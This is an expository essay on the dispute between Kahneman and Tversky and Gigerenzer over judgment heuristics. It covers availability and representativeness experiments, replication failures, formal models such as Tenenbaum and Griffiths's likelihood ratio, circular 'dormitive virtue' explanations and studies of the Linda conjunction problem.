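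Their example was Gestalt psychology, a school founded in the early twentieth century that studied how people see separate elements as wholes. Its rule of similarity says that people group elements that look alike, and its rule of good continuation says that they see lines as continuing smoothly. If two curves of dots cross, and the dots are red to the left of the crossing and blue to the right, good continuation predicts that people will see two smooth curves, each half red and half blue. Similarity predicts that they will see a red wedge and a blue wedge that touch at the tips. The rules don't determine which pattern people will see, but psychologists still find them valuable.

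Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that the principles "long outlived premature attempts at modeling". They thought it unwise of Gigerenzer to prescribe process models as the main way to make progress.

The Gestalt rules show that an incomplete principle can still be useful as a description of what people see, but the example doesn't suit Kahneman and Tversky's purpose. They wrote in the same article that the main goal of research on heuristics was "to understand the cognitive processes" that lead to good and bad judgments, and Gigerenzer agreed with this goal. If representativeness is an empirical generalization, as Tversky reportedly said at Stanford in 1990, it doesn't need a model, but the process still needs explaining.

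The failure of the early models also doesn't show that building them was a mistake, since a failed model can help researchers see what a better one would have to explain. And we tend to remember the vague principles that turned out well, though psychologists may have had many others that didn't.

The warning against legislation is more convincing. If journals in 1973 had rejected every study without a process model, nobody would have learned how closely the two rankings of Tom W.'s fields agree. Gigerenzer didn't really dispute this. He found it understandable that Kahneman and Tversky described the heuristics only loosely in the early 1970s. But he objected that the heuristics were still just as vague after 25 years and many experiments, and he feared that they would be no clearer in another 25.

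### Wrong or indeterminate

Kahneman and Tversky ended their postscript by recommending that psychologists build on representativeness, availability and anchoring. Gigerenzer asked what sort of building can occur "without first daring to be precise". Here he distinguished theories that fail because they are wrong from theories that fail because they are indeterminate, and suggested that indeterminacy may be worse.

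The claim that people rank the fields Tom W. might be studying by similarity is definite, and the experiment could have refuted it. The more general claim is that people judge probabilities with a small number of heuristics. If the students had followed the base rates, a psychologist could have kept this claim by saying that they had anchored on them. Kahneman and Tversky had good evidence for the claim about Tom W., while Gigerenzer objects to the general one, so both sides could be right.

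An indeterminate theory can be worse than a wrong one, because when a definite prediction fails, researchers know that they have to change something. But a vague idea can also survive until somebody makes it precise, as Rabin did with the law of small numbers, while a bad model might have discredited the idea before then. An indeterminate theory therefore does the most harm when people treat it as finished and stop working on it.

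Commentators have mostly sided with Gigerenzer on this part of the dispute. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins goes through the 1996 exchange claim by claim and considers the call for process models Gigerenzer's strongest argument, though he has much less sympathy for the attack on the findings. Vranas disagreed with Gigerenzer about norms but thought his remarks on method were "on the right track".

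### Attribute substitution

Six years after the exchange, Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that one process, attribute substitution, is behind many of the heuristics. When a person has to judge a target attribute that doesn't come readily to mind, such as probability, they instead report the value of a related attribute that does, such as similarity. They usually don't notice the switch. If they do, they adjust the answer or abandon it.

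In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman conceded that the 1974 article had not defined a heuristic, and that the word had referred at various times to a principle, a process or a source of cues. He thought this vagueness had done no damage. But the new definition did change what counts as a heuristic. It excludes anchoring, because an anchor brings a particular value of the target attribute to mind and doesn't replace the attribute with another. It also admits many new heuristics, since any related attribute qualifies if it comes to mind easily enough.

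An unlimited supply of heuristics might make it even easier to find one for every result. Kahneman's main safeguard is to require that the substitute be accessible, his term for something that comes to mind easily. The account can therefore make predictions only if researchers can measure or change accessibility without looking at the judgment they want to explain.

Researchers can sometimes change how accessible an attribute is and see whether judgments change as Kahneman's account predicts, as they did in a 1988 study. College students were asked how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question made students think about how satisfied they were with their love lives,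 and they then used this feeling to answer the question about life in general.

Researchers can also prime the target attribute, making it easier to think of. *An indirect debiasing method* reports that people's estimates of likelihood are less biased after such priming. Researchers can measure accessibility too, because judgments of less accessible attributes should take longer and suffer more when people have to remember a string of digits at the same time.

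Kahneman also tried to specify when people correct an intuitive answer. He argued that they do so if a rule they accept comes to mind early enough. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and his colleagues, people were most likely to reason statistically about games of chance, sometimes did so about sports, and seldom did so about an individual's psychology. Other experimenters found that people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians. Time pressure makes correction less likely, and, surprisingly, a good mood does too. Kahneman even cites Gigerenzer's urn experiment in support, because pulling the personality sketches from the urn by hand reminds people that they are dealing with a random sample.

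Kahneman denied that this argument is circular, on the grounds that psychologists know enough about what brings rules to mind. Yet he also wrote that there was "no general theoretical account of accessibility and no prospect of one emerging soon". His reply applies the measurement argument to accessibility. It works when researchers establish what is accessible before they look at the judgment, as in the study of dating and happiness, but not when they infer from a wrong answer that the right rule failed to come to mind. In the Tom W. study, for example, the students knew about base rates and distrusted the sketch, and the main evidence that base rates didn't occur to them is that they didn't use them.

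The claim that people don't notice the substitution is easier to test. In *Biased but in Doubt*, participants read descriptions of people drawn at random from mixed groups, such as carpenters and policemen, and decided which group each person most likely belonged to. In some problems the description and the group sizes suggested the same answer, and in others they conflicted. People who followed the description when the two conflicted were less confident than when they agreed. They seem to have sensed a problem with their answers without correcting them. Kahneman's account would not lead us to expect this.

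## Availability and representativeness turned into testable models

Kahneman's account of attribute substitution, like the older idea of availability, depends on how easily things come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, suggested two ways to assess this ease. A researcher can count the instances a person recalls, or the person can sense how easy recall would be without necessarily recalling any, much as people can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it.

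The two measures usually agree. Tversky and Kahneman gave some participants seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes, and had others do the naming. Across 16 categories, the estimates and the actual numbers correlated at 0.93. To find out whether number or ease affects a judgment, an experimenter therefore has to vary one without the other.

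### Letters, names and paths

In the article's best-known experiment, participants judged whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words with at least three letters. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 participants thought that most of them were more common in first place. The median estimate for each letter was a ratio of two to one in favor of first place. For K, the true ratio is about two to one the other way. Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by saying that people find it easier to think of words that begin with K, but they didn't measure whether this was so.

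They did measure recall in the experiment with lists of famous men and women. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Among listeners who instead judged which sex was more numerous, 80 out of 99 chose the one with the famous names. This second group may have relied on how many names they remembered or on how easily the names came to mind. The difference matters because people always base their judgments on what comes to mind, as the psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982, and availability is a rather trivial idea if it means only this.

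Other researchers gave "availability" still more meanings, including recency, salience, memorability and vividness, which Gigerenzer lists in his essay for the Association for Psychological Science. These are mostly reasons why something comes to mind, and they don't explain how a person turns it into a judgment. For example, a vivid plane crash may make crashes both easier to recall and more numerous in memory, so vividness alone doesn't show which of the two a person uses to judge how common crashes are.

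The 1973 article was more successful at predicting when people would use availability and when they would use representativeness. Participants saw a diagram of six rows, each with five X's and one O, and considered paths that pass through one symbol in each row. Of 73 people, 54 thought that more paths had six X's than had five X's and one O, but 33 percent have six X's and 40 percent have five. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this error, because X's are everywhere in the diagram and a path made only of X's is the easiest to trace. They then turned the diagram into a card game, in which six players each receive a card from a deck that is five-sixths X's. This time, 71 of 82 people correctly thought that five X's and one O would be more common. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted this too, because that outcome has the same proportions as the deck. At least here, they said in advance that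 people would use availability when a problem displays individual instances and representativeness when it states the overall proportion.

### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed an experiment in which the number of examples people recall and the ease of recalling them predict opposite results. They asked 40 students to describe six or twelve examples of their own assertive behavior, or of their own unassertive behavior, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can think of eight or nine such examples easily but struggle to get past ten. People who judge by the number of examples should therefore feel more assertive after recalling twelve assertive acts than after six, while people who judge by ease should feel less assertive, reasoning that an assertive person wouldn't have found it so hard. The predictions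 reverse for unassertive behavior.

The ratings favored ease, as the top row of the table shows. Higher numbers mean more assertive.

| Experiment | 6 assertive | 12 assertive | 6 unassertive | 12 unassertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| With music that can't explain the ease or difficulty | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| With music that can explain it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

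In a second experiment, with 158 students, Schwarz and his colleagues tested whether students who needed twelve examples ran out of good ones and finished with weak ones. Two judges rated the last two examples on some of the lists, and they found those on the long lists at least as strong as those on the short lists.

The other two rows come from a third experiment, in which 78 students listened to meditation music while they wrote. The experimenters told some of them that the music helped people remember assertive behavior, and others that it helped people remember feeling insecure. Students who easily recalled six assertive acts could attribute the ease to the first kind of music, and students who struggled to recall twelve could attribute the difficulty to the second. When students could attribute their experience to the music, they no longer treated ease as information about themselves,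 and the pattern in their ratings reversed. *The availability heuristic revisited* used the same method with 28 students who estimated frequencies. Their estimates were lowest when they believed that something irrelevant had helped them recall instances, and highest when they believed that it had hindered them.

The account included a step that experimenters could alter, and it predicted the effect of altering it. Kahneman praised it for this in 2011, writing that being able to reverse a pattern of behavior proves that you understand it.

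### What happened when others repeated it

Larger experiments have not found the effect. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a team that repeated 12 experiments on a nationally representative sample replicated all but the assertiveness experiment, which they repeated with 1,323 participants. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* reports another failed replication, with 661 participants. It also reports three experiments in which witnesses gave few or many reasons for identifying someone, or few or many examples of a good or bad memory. In three of its four experiments, people found the longer task harder, but this had no detectable effect on how confident or assertive they said they were.

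Yet Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) had combined the results of many published and unpublished studies and found a moderate effect, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The two sides disagree about this correction. A correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant in a study of 40 people, but only 0.05 in a study of 1,323. If journals publish mostly significant results, the small studies they publish will report large effects even when there is no real effect. To correct for this, analysts plot each study's effect against its sampling error and extrapolate to a study with no sampling error.

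Replication Index found that the 2017 estimate depended heavily on seven data points with fewer than ten participants each. Six came from a single dissertation, whose author had split the results from 198 children by age and topic. When larger studies counted for more, the estimated correlation fell to 0.006. In a new set of 128 published tests, 83 percent were significant, but the distribution of their results suggested that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant.

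The estimate of zero depends partly on the method. A correction that uses the square of the sampling error gives 0.18 for the new set, though the blog argues against using it there. Some results also look more reliable than others. In three experiments, people who recalled many low-priced products rated a store as more expensive than did people who recalled a few. Ease of recall may matter more for stores because people have less settled opinions about them than about their own character. But the original finding, about assertiveness, now has little support.

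The word "availability" alone would have fit either outcome, because a psychologist could attribute higher ratings after six examples to the ease of recalling them and higher ratings after twelve to the number recalled. Schwarz and his colleagues tested a more specific version, which the results could have contradicted.

### Measuring recall of words

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, retested the letter problem, adding measurements that the 1973 study had left out. They worked in German and compared the first position with the second. They measured the number of words recalled by giving 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in one of the positions, and ease of recall by timing 20 others as they thought of a single such word. If people judge by number, someone who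 comes up with six words that begin with the letter and four that have it in second place should estimate that it comes first 60 percent of the time.

For all 13 letters, the typical student found words that begin with the letter at least as easily as words that have it in second place. Both versions of availability therefore predict that people will favor the first position even for letters that seldom occur there. The researchers compared these predictions with two rivals. One was that people know only that consonants tend to come first and vowels second. The other was that people keep a fairly accurate record of each letter but give estimates that are too close to the middle:

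estimate = 50% + 0.3 × (true percentage − 50%)

The 0.3 came from a 1953 experiment. R comes first rather than second about 20 percent of the time, so the formula predicts an estimate of 41 percent.

Across three studies with 581 students, this last account did best. Its predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.46 to 0.49 for the rule about vowels and consonants, 0.29 to 0.45 for speed of recall and 0.19 to 0.35 for number. Even students who had just spent 90 seconds on each of several word lists gave much the same estimates as everyone else. Gigerenzer later wrote that ease and number did "not correlate" with the frequency judgments. This is too strong, since all the correlations were positive, but both versions predicted the estimates less well than the other two accounts.

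Sedlmeier and colleagues suspected that the original result came from the choice of letters. Most English consonants, 12 out of 20, are more common in first place than in third, but Tversky and Kahneman used five that are not. People whose estimates lie too close to the middle will overestimate how often such letters come first. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a pull toward the middle can't push estimates past it. K comes first about 33 percent of the time, for which the formula gives 45 percent, but the participants in 1973 said 67 percent. The original result may also be less solid than its fame suggests. When the psychologist Peter White tested ten consonants in English, people correctly judged that N, R and V are more common in third place.

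### Deaths among friends and deaths in the newspaper

Sarah Lichtenstein and four colleagues reported in 1978 that students thought car accidents killed about 350 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was about 1.5. Lichtenstein's team attributed such errors to availability, because accidents are more dramatic than diabetes. For decades hardly anyone questioned this explanation or derived a prediction from it.

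Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested availability both as the number of cases recalled and as ease of recall. They asked students which of two causes of death killed more people in Germany, or which of two cancers or infections was more common. For number, they had people count the cases they could remember among family, friends and acquaintances. If a group remembers 30 cases of one disease and 10 of another, the model predicts that 75 percent will choose the first. For ease, they counted how often newspapers mentioned each risk, on the theory that people process familiar words more easily. In a second study they also timed how quickly students recognized the name of each disease. As before, they included an account on which people know the true frequencies but give estimates pulled toward the middle, here by only 10 percent.

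The table shows how well each account's predictions correlated with the share of people who chose each risk.

| Account | Causes of death | Cancers | Infections | Cancers, second study | Infections, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases recalled | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Ease, from newspaper mentions | 0.43 | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Ease, from speed of recognition | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.28 | −0.11 |
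| True frequency, pulled toward the middle | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Number predicted judgments well here and ease predicted them badly, except that newspaper mentions predicted the judgments about cancer. With letters, speed, the measure of ease, had predicted judgments better than number. Part of the reason for the reversal may be that the researchers measured ease differently in the two articles. Another difference is that people can sensibly count deaths among their friends, but nobody has a personal stock of words with R in second place.

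The two leading accounts make different mistakes. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most students chose the rarer risk, which an account that assumes people know the true order can never predict. The account that assumes people count cases among friends correctly predicted 162 of these errors, but it also predicted errors in 74 pairs that most students got right. It often made no prediction for an individual student. In the second study, the typical student had a usable difference in remembered cases for only 24 percent of the pairs, because few people know anyone with leprosy or cholera. Where there was a difference, it predicted 78 percent of the choices about cancers and 63 percent of those about infections.

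Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people have several strategies and switch between them. Gigerenzer's 1996 complaint about the heuristics, that nobody knows when each one operates, could be made here too. The researchers give a partial answer when they suggest that people may turn to familiarity or a general sense of frequency if they can't remember a single case. An experimenter could test this by separating the pairs for which a person remembers cases from the rest.

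### A formula for representativeness

Kahneman and Tversky had argued that they could measure representativeness without defining it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, defined it anyway, at least in the sense of being a good example of a category or process. On their account, data represent a hypothesis well if they are more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternatives:

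representativeness = log (probability of the data under the hypothesis ÷ average probability of the data under the alternatives)

The average gives more weight to alternatives that were more plausible to begin with.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the alternative is that it has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of five tosses with a probability of 1/32. For the coin of unknown bias, we average over all the possible biases, and the probability of a particular sequence with h heads and t tails is h! × t! ÷ (h + t + 1)!. This gives

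- HHTHT: 3! × 2! ÷ 6! = 1/60, so the score is log(60/32), or about 0.63
- HHHHH: 5! × 0! ÷ 6! = 1/6, so the score is log(6/32), or about −1.67

A fair coin is equally likely to produce HHTHT and HHHHH, but HHTHT is evidence that the coin is fair, while HHHHH is evidence that it isn't. People who call HHTHT "more likely" may be judging which sequence is better evidence of a fair coin.

The formula also clarifies the neglect of base rates. By Bayes' rule, the posterior log odds of a hypothesis equal its representativeness score plus its prior log odds. The score is therefore the correct answer without the base rate. A personality sketch that is four times as likely to describe an engineer as a lawyer scores log 4 whether the group contains 30 engineers or 70. Someone who reports only this score will give the same answer in both cases.

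In 1995, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage had suggested more simply that representativeness, to the extent that it can be defined, is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. By this definition HHTHT and HHHHH are equally representative of a fair coin, but people don't see them that way. Tenenbaum and Griffiths found the same problem with objects. They showed 138 students a batch of factory parts of various sizes and asked how well different samples of three represented the batch. Three parts of nearly average size are the most probable sample, because average sizes are the most common. But the students gave them 5.2 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for a sample that varied about as much as the whole batch. Other students gave three robins 5.1 as a sample of birds, and a robin, an eagle and a seagull 6.3, although people rate robins individually as the most typical birds.

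In a further experiment, 278 students rated how well four sequences of eight tosses represented a fair coin, a coin that always alternates, a coin that mostly comes up heads and a coin that always comes up heads. The formula's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for plain probability and 0.92 for a model based on similarity. The similarity model had more adjustable parameters, which makes its close score less impressive. None of these students judged probabilities, so the experiments test only what people mean by a representative sample. The evidence that people use representativeness to judge probability still comes from studies such as the one about Tom W.

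### Choosing the alternatives

The scores depend on which alternatives a person considers. Tenenbaum and Griffiths work out an example in which the coin is probably fair but might have two heads or come up heads three times in five. HHTHT then scores 0.59, about the same as before, while HHHHH drops to −2.85.

With other sequences, even the ranking can change. People think H-T-H-T-T-H is more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T. Against a coin of unknown bias, both score 0.78, because both have three heads and three tails. To explain why people judge them differently, we must add an alternative that produces runs. Suppose half of the weight goes to a coin that repeats its last outcome 80 percent of the time. The first sequence now scores 1.39 and the second −0.43. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, showed that one existing measure of randomness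 is equivalent to assuming that a particular simple machine generates the sequences that aren't random.

A researcher who picked the alternatives after seeing the answers could fit almost anything, which is the same complaint Gigerenzer made about the label. In the experiment with four kinds of coin, Tenenbaum and Griffiths limited the alternatives to the four processes they had asked about. Rabin's urn restricts its user in a different way. It describes what people expect from the next toss, while the formula scores tosses that have already happened.

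The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer also use a likelihood ratio, but they compare one group with another. They call a trait representative of a group if it is much more common there than in the comparison group. If 10 percent of Irish people and 1 percent of other people have red hair, the ratio is 10. Red hair is then highly representative of the Irish, even though 90 percent of them don't have it. When there is only one alternative, Tenenbaum and Griffiths's score is the logarithm of this ratio.

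In the economists' model, people multiply the true share of each trait by its ratio raised to a power θ, and then scale the results to add up to 100 percent. They judge correctly if θ is 0, but if it is 0.5, they will think that 27 percent of the Irish have red hair. The model predicts that beliefs about the same group will change with the group people compare it to, which doesn't follow from the word "representativeness".

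### Two kinds of similarity

None of these formulas describes the steps a person takes to reach a judgment. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggest that similarity may be the mechanism and that their formula explains why it works as it does. But similarity could work in several ways. Suppose a person has met 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a stranger is four times as similar to each of the engineers as to each of the lawyers. If the person compares the stranger with one typical engineer and one typical lawyer, they will put the chance that the stranger is an engineer at 80 percent. If they instead add up the stranger's similarity to everyone they remember, they will weigh 4 × 30 against 1 × 70 and get the correct answer, 63 percent.

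Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson compared these two accounts in 2008, using a task that people learned from examples. The errors usually attributed to representativeness appeared early in training and lasted longer when the task was more complex. The model in which people store individual examples fit their answers best. If this is right, people neglect base rates partly because they remember too few examples to add up. For instance, someone who has only read that a group contains 30 engineers has no memories of those engineers to add up.

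Tenenbaum and Griffiths report a case in which the choice matters even more. In an earlier study by other researchers, people had judged arguments such as "horses, cows and rhinos have a certain property, therefore all mammals do". Such an argument should be strong if its sample of animals represents mammals well. One way to measure the sample's similarity to mammals in general is to add up every mammal's similarity to all three animals. Another is to count only each mammal's similarity to the closest of the three. Horses, cows and rhinos do well on the first measure because they resemble each other and many other large animals, but they do worse on the second because none of them is much like a mouse or a dolphin.

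Across 45 arguments, the closest match had a correlation of 0.88 with people's judgments, the sum −0.26, and the Bayesian formula 0.80. The difference between the closest match and the Bayesian formula was not significant. Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion that people judge by similarity was therefore a good first step if similarity means the closest match, but not if it means the sum, which correlated negatively with people's judgments here. "Representativeness" could mean either, so researchers had to write down both models and test them to find out which one fit.

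## Redescription and circular explanation

A one-word label such as "representativeness" at least refers to something other than the behavior it is meant to explain. Kahneman and Tversky could measure resemblance and judged probability in separate groups of people because the two are different things. A redescription only restates the behavior, so researchers have just one thing to measure.

Gigerenzer's standard example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor describes a mock examination in the play. Doctors ask a candidate why opium makes people sleep, and he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue" whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

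### Belief bias, matching bias and the professor

Gigerenzer thinks that psychologists often explain their findings in the same way. Suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises would still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But the conclusion happens to be true, and people are more willing to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias.

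The psychologist Jonathan Evans wrote in 2003 that people try to reason logically, as the experimenter asks, but that their prior beliefs are very hard to suppress and compete for control of the answer. Gigerenzer objects that this only repeats the finding that both logic and belief influence people's answers. He is mostly right, although "hard to suppress" does imply that telling people to ignore their beliefs won't remove the effect. Still, we can't predict from Evans's sentence which arguments people will get wrong, or how often.

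Matching bias comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show, for example, A, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, because a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 3. If the rule instead says that a card with an A does *not* have a 3 on the other side, the A and the 3 are the right cards, and many people choose them again. Psychologists explained this by saying that people treat the cards mentioned in the rule as relevant.

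In his essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer calls this explanation, too, about as close to a circular restatement as one can get, but it does exclude a plausible rival. With the original rule, people might choose the A and the 3 because they are looking for cards that could confirm it. Under the rule with "not", the confirming cards would be the A and the 7, so people who still choose the 3 are not looking for confirmation. The explanation still lacks any reason why mentioning a card makes it seem relevant.

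In a third example, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people did better on a general knowledge test after writing down whatever came to mind about professors. They proposed that thinking about professors activates a stereotype, which activates intelligence, which leads to intelligent behavior. Gigerenzer points out that this doesn't explain how a few minutes of thinking about professors could help anyone answer a quiz question. When 23 laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2018, they found almost no difference. The original explanation fits a chance result as well as a real effect, so it gave nobody a reason to doubt the effect.

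### What a dormitive virtue tells us

Philosophers call a tendency like opium's a disposition. An object has a disposition if it would do a certain thing under certain conditions, as a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Philosophers have complained about explanations of this kind since Molière's time. In 1665, Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question".

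Taylor shows that explaining opium's effect by its dormitive virtue is open to one of two common complaints, depending on what the virtue is. If it is simply the fact that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the explanation is circular. If it is something in the opium beyond that regularity, the explanation is mysterious, because we know nothing about this extra thing except its effect. Other critics accept that the virtue exists and complain only that the doctor doesn't say how it works.

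The best-known defense comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986). Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that this information can be very thin or even negative. For example, explaining that a CIA agent was present at a politician's death by coincidence tells us that there was no plot. Lewis then imagines opium merchants who know that their product is inert and secretly give a real sleeping drug to every patient who takes it. A doctor who mentions a dormitive virtue rules this out and tells us that the cause of the sleep involves something about the opium itself.

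The answer is even more useful when the question is about a difference between two people. In Taylor's example, Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not. Mentioning the virtue helps to pick out the opium from everything else that differed between their evenings, so a chemist would know where to start looking.

The chemist hopes to find the disposition's causal basis, the property that produces the effect. One disposition can have several causal bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some things are fragile because their atoms are arranged irregularly and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Similarly, two people may turn down an unfair offer for different reasons, and a psychologist who attributes a dislike of unfairness to both will miss the difference.

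Some philosophers conclude that dispositions don't cause anything. If the arrangement of a glass's atoms is enough to make it break when struck, its fragility isn't needed as a further cause. Others reply that an event can have more than one sufficient cause, as when either half of a large rock would have been enough to break a window. In physics, some explanations may have to end with a disposition, since an electron's charge has no known basis in anything smaller. Nobody thinks that belief bias is fundamental in this way, so it is always reasonable to ask a psychologist what its basis is.

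Lewis's defense is weaker in psychology than for opium, because a disposition may depend on things outside its owner. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key would lose its power to open his front door if someone changed the lock, although the key would stay the same. When people answer a question wrongly, we often want to know whether the cause is the people or the question. A term such as "belief bias" sounds like a property of the people, but psychologists use it without having ruled out the question as the cause.

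A redescription is therefore useful roughly to the extent that it rules out rival explanations. There are enough experiments on two of Gigerenzer's cases to determine which explanations each one rules out.

### Linda and the "transparent" answer

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this can't be more probable:

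probability of (A and B) ≤ probability of A

Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to representativeness, since Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

According to Gigerenzer, the proportion of people who make the conjunction error in the Linda problem falls from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less when they estimate how many of 100 or 200 women like Linda belong to each group. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that under such conditions "the correct answer is made transparent", and elsewhere that people respond to "a salient cue". Gigerenzer compared this to saying that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive properties. It doesn't explain why frequencies make the answer transparent.

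His quotations leave out part of the account. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that when people think about numbers of individuals, they can picture the individuals as tokens or areas, and so notice that one set lies inside the other. They tested this in 1983 with a description of a health survey of 100 men. Participants estimated how many had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When the questions asked for percentages, 65 percent of participants gave the smaller set the higher figure. When the questions asked for numbers of men, 25 percent did, and this fell to 11 percent when the experimenters reversed the order of the questions.

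If frequencies help people notice that one set includes another, they should help only people who think about both sets. Kahneman and Tversky therefore predicted that frequencies would help little if a different group judged each set. They contrasted this with a view they attributed to Gigerenzer, that people make the error only when they judge the probability of a single event. On that view, estimates of numbers should obey the rule even when a different group judges each set.

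They asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description:

- 36 students estimated how many were high school teachers, bank tellers, and "bank tellers and active feminists".
- 33 students estimated only the teachers and the bank tellers.
- 31 students estimated only the teachers and the "bank tellers and active feminists".

The students chose their answers from 11 ranges. Among the 36 who saw both critical categories, 64 percent obeyed the rule. In the groups that saw only one of the two, the median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, a significant difference contrary to the rule.

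Kahneman and Tversky predicted this from a claim about what people have to notice, and nobody could have predicted it from the word "transparent". If the separate groups had obeyed the rule, that would have counted against the claim. So Gigerenzer's comparison with opium was unfair to the account as a whole, but he was right that nobody had worked out which cues are more salient than others. More than a third of the students who saw both categories still broke the rule, and the account doesn't explain why they failed to notice what the others noticed.

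### Can separate groups make an error?

Gigerenzer objected that the result wasn't a conjunction fallacy. The fallacy is supposed to be an inconsistency within one person's judgments, and no student in the separate groups judged both categories. He had a similar objection to another Kahneman and Tversky example, in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing" and how many have "n" as the next-to-last letter. Every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" in that position, but the median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by availability, since words that end in "ing" come to mind more easily. Gigerenzer noted that if the same people answered both questions, they did so at different times, with other tasks in between.

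Randomly assigned groups can show that people are disposed to answer two questions inconsistently, even if nobody answers both. Kahneman and Tversky compared rejecting such evidence to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs.

Comparisons between groups can mislead. When the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had separate groups rate how large a number is, 9 came out larger than 221, presumably because people compared 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. Ratings of size have no fixed unit, so each group can use the scale differently. The two groups of Stanford students, by contrast, were both estimating how many women out of 1,000 fit a description.

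Whether the students made an error matters for the dispute about rationality but not for testing the explanation. Either way, the students gave higher numbers for the smaller category, as Kahneman and Tversky had predicted. In their postscript, they complained that Gigerenzer offered no alternative explanation of this result.

### The meaning of "probable" and the meaning of "and"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, offered an explanation of why frequencies help when people see both categories. They argued that people understand "probability" in one of its ordinary senses rather than the mathematical one. Comparing the two answers mathematically doesn't require the description of Linda, but people assume that the experimenter included it for a reason. They therefore take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which makes the description relevant.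 Asking how many women are in each category leaves less room for this interpretation.

In one of their studies, 18 students in Munich ranked the statements about Linda, and 15 of them broke the rule. The students then explained the word "probability", as the problem used it, to an imaginary participant whose German was poor. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases had a mathematical meaning, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The study was small, and the students had already answered the problem, so some of them may have chosen a meaning that fit their answers. But the explanation makes specific predictions. People should make the error just as often when the question asks how "believable" each statement is, and cues about sets should hardly matter once the question asks for frequencies.

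A misunderstanding of "probability" can't explain the Stanford result, because those students estimated numbers of women. Ralph Hertwig therefore suggested that they had misunderstood "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either, and some students may have read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. In 1997 he repeated the experiment with 30 students in each group. They estimated that, of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

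Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Both Hertwig and Kahneman accepted that the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" was unambiguous. Kahneman predicted people would still give it higher estimates than "bank tellers" alone, and Hertwig predicted they would not. They also used a sketch of James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, who seems likely to be an artist and unlikely to be a Republican.

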